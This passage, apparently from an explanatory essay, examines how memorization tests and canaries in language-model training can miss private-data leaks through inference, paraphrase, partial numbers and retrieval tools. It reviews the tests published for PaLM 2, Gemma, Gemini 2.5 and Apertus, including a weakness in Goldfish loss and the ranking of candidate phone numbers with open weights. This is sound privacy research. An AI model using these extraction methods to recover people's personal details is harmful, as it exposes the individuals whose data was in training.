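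Mireshghallah and Li also reviewed 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025 and classified 92% of them as work on either memorized training data or protecting users' chats from direct exposure. Their criticism of these priorities doesn't make canary tests wrong, but a support assistant that can search the customer database may leak far more through that search than through its weights. A canary in the training emails would not detect that leak.

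A model can also infer facts about a person from its training data. Wei and colleagues planted invented chats in which each username belonged to someone with a particular set of traits and hobbies. Given a username, their largest models did little better than chance at picking the right description from ten. When the researchers instead gave a description and asked which of ten usernames matched it, the best attack was right 34% of the time for chats repeated 64 times. The models had connected usernames to facts that the chats only implied, which the first test did not reveal.

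A model can also cause harm by combining true fragments. In their attack on GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues found outputs that joined memorized snippets from unrelated sources. They describe this as a violation of *contextual integrity*, the principle that information should stay within the setting in which people shared it. If the support assistant attached one customer's name to another's complaint about unpaid bills, the statement would be false and damaging even if every word came from the training data.

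A simpler gap is that a model can reveal private information in different words. An email might say "I lost my job in March and can't pay until the summer", and the assistant might later tell someone that this customer is unemployed and behind on payments. A search for matching text would miss this. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found about three times as many memorized sequences when it accepted close matches as when it required exact ones. The looser rule flagged 7.2% of sequences from a collection of computer code and 1.9% from a collection of chats. Even that rule depends on shared wording, so it would miss a full paraphrase.

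Exact matching also misses partial leaks. Subramani and colleagues found that Pythia models reproduced the area codes of real phone numbers much more often than the full numbers. An area code can reveal roughly where someone lives, although a model can sometimes guess the code from a town named in the prompt.

The company could plant canaries to test for some of these harms. It could invent customers with distinctive circumstances, include some of them in the training data, and ask the model about them in wording that differs from their records. It would then need to compare the answers with those about invented customers left out of training, because a model can guess that a customer is unemployed much more easily than it can guess a random code.

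### What developers have published

Google's 2023 report on PaLM 2 included tests of whether the model reproduced planted canaries, as Schwarzschild and colleagues note. Google's reports on later models instead describe tests on passages sampled from the real training data. *Gemma* (2024) reports some potentially personal details among the memorized passages. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports none, using detection software that tends to flag too much text as personal.

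*Gemini 2.5* (2025) also reports no personal information in memorized outputs. The developers ran the standard discoverable-extraction test, with 50-token prompts and endings, on a sample of more than 700,000 training documents. Because they tested real documents, the result doesn't need to be extrapolated from canaries. If the sample was random, the test would probably extract personal information from fewer than about 4 in a million training documents.

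But most documents don't contain a private phone number. If, hypothetically, one in a thousand did, the test would have covered only 700 of them, and the limit for those would be about 0.4%. The test also used only one prompt length. It counted personal details only when the surrounding text counted as memorized, so a model that recalled a phone number but reworded the rest of the sentence could pass.

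*Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open Swiss models, gives enough detail to check each premise. The developers trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on up to 15 trillion tokens, using Goldfish loss. They planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, between 1 and 128 times. They prompted the models with up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens with the original. The average score was about 0.18 at every repetition count, the same as for passages that were not planted.

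Of 10,672 probes, 22 scored 0.7 or higher. All came from famous works that also appear many times on the web, such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. Goldfish loss decides whether to skip a token based on the 50 tokens before it, so it skips the same tokens in every identical copy. If a web page has different line breaks, goldfish loss skips different tokens, and the model can learn from one copy what it missed in another. The planted copies were identical, so they did not reveal this weakness. The developers discovered it only because some of their canaries also had unplanted copies on the web.

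That directly contradicts the premise that models learn canaries the way they learn real records. It matters for personal data because people's contact details often appear on many pages with different layouts. The developers planted the passages only in the first 12 trillion tokens of the larger model's training, so the test doesn't cover details that appeared only in the last 3 trillion. They also left personal details in the code and mathematics data, where their detection rules raised too many false alarms.

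The passages are also poor stand-ins for the most vulnerable records. A 500-token passage has about ten skipped tokens, enough to interrupt a long quotation. If the skipped tokens fall at random, a ten-token phone number has about an 82% chance of containing none (0.98¹⁰). An attacker who knows the words just before the number can start there and avoid the earlier gaps. The test may therefore show good protection for books while phone numbers are much less protected. The developers also treat the reproduction of tables and lists as learning a template, with lower privacy risk, but tables can contain personal data, as a staff phone list does.

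The published test gave the attacker generous prompts, and the developers tried both greedy decoding and sampling. But anyone can download the weights and use them to rank candidate phone numbers, which the test didn't do. It also used only 667 canary passages at each repetition count for each model, so even if none were extracted, the extraction rate for similar passages could be as high as 0.45%.

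Together with the earlier comparison of Goldfish and ordinary models, the Apertus results are good evidence that Goldfish loss reduces exact copying of long stretches of repeated text, but weak evidence about whether the models have memorized someone's phone number.

### What the support company can say

The company could defend this statement: "We planted 3,000 random codes four times each, then made 100 attempts to recover each code using the customer's name and our reply template. We recovered none of them, so the recovery rate from this model for codes planted and tested this way is probably below 0.1%."

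It could not defend this one: "Fewer than one in a thousand of our customers' account codes can be extracted from our model."
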